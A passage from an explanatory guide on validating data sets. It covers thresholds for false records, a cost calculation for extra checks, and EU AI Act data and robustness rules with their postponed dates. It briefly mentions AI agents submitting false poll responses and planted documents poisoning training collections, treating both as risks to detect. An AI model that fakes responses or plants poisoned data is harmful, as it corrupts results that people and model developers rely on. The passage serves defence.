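4. Estimate how many false records could remain, using the highest plausible miss rate.
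5. Compare that number with the one from step 1.

Westwood calculates that in a close election, as few as 10 false responses could change which candidate leads a poll of 1,500. If 4% of the responses are false, a check that misses 10% of those 60 leaves six, so the pollster can accept the data, but with little room for error. If the check might miss half of the responses from a new AI agent, up to 30 could remain, and the pollster should hold the data back until someone has tested the check on that agent.

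The requirements get stricter as the possible harm increases:

| What false records could do | Accept if | Hold back if | Reject if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly change an average | People have read a random sample and the fault rate is tolerable | One supplier or group looks much worse than the rest | The fault rate is high enough to change the answer |
| Change an important result, but only in large numbers | The main sources are traceable, an outside count agrees, and too few false records could remain to matter | The checks are untested on data like these | The supplier refuses access to the records, or the totals contradict reliable outside counts |
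| Do serious harm in small numbers | Every source is traceable, independent checks agree, and someone will test and monitor whatever is built from the data | Some sources are untraced but can be removed or investigated | Nobody can establish where the records came from |

The bottom row relies heavily on where the data came from because reading and classifying can't rule out a few hundred planted documents in a very large collection. Most web text would not meet that row's standard. A developer who uses such text anyway accepts a risk that validation hasn't removed, and should test the finished model for the harm those documents could cause.

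Holding a data set back is worthwhile only if a further check could change the decision. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a data set contains enough false records to cause $2 million of damage, and that replacing it would cost $300,000. Accepting it now has an expected cost of $100,000, compared with $300,000 for rejecting it. Suppose also that a further check costs $20,000, detects the problem 80% of the time when it exists, and raises no false alarms. The expected cost is then $52,000: $20,000 for the check, $12,000 for a 4% chance of having to replace the data, and $20,000 for a 1% chance of damage that the check misses. The company should therefore hold the data back and run the check.

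The 5% probability is the least reliable figure in this calculation. For accidental errors, a validator can often estimate it from earlier batches from the same supplier. For deliberate falsehood there is usually no such record, so it is safer to check whether the decision changes when the probability is five or ten times as high. At 25%, the expected damage from accepting the data without a check would be $500,000, which is more than even outright rejection would cost.

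### What the EU AI Act requires

European Union law will require developers of high-risk AI systems to do some of this. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and safety components of products such as medical devices.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the data used to train and test these systems. Developers must address how they collected, labelled and cleaned the data, where it came from, what they assume it measures, and what gaps or biases it has. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. In the Act, "validation data" means data used to evaluate and adjust a model, not data that somebody has validated.

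Article 15 requires the finished system to be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, and its instructions to state how accurate it is. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output.

None of these articles sets a maximum error rate or a minimum test size. A developer could report 99% accuracy on a reference set that looks nothing like the real data, and compliance would depend on how regulators interpreted words such as "appropriate" and "representative". Technical standards should eventually add detail, but they are late, which is one reason legislators postponed the rules.

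The high-risk obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for products under existing EU safety laws. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for the products, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). These dates won't move if the standards are still missing. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

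Some provisions already help with validation. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that developers and users of AI systems in general, not only developers of high-risk ones, may now process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have also had to publish a summary of their training content, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them if they don't. A summary can show that a developer used a particular large collection, but not whether anybody checked the documents in it.
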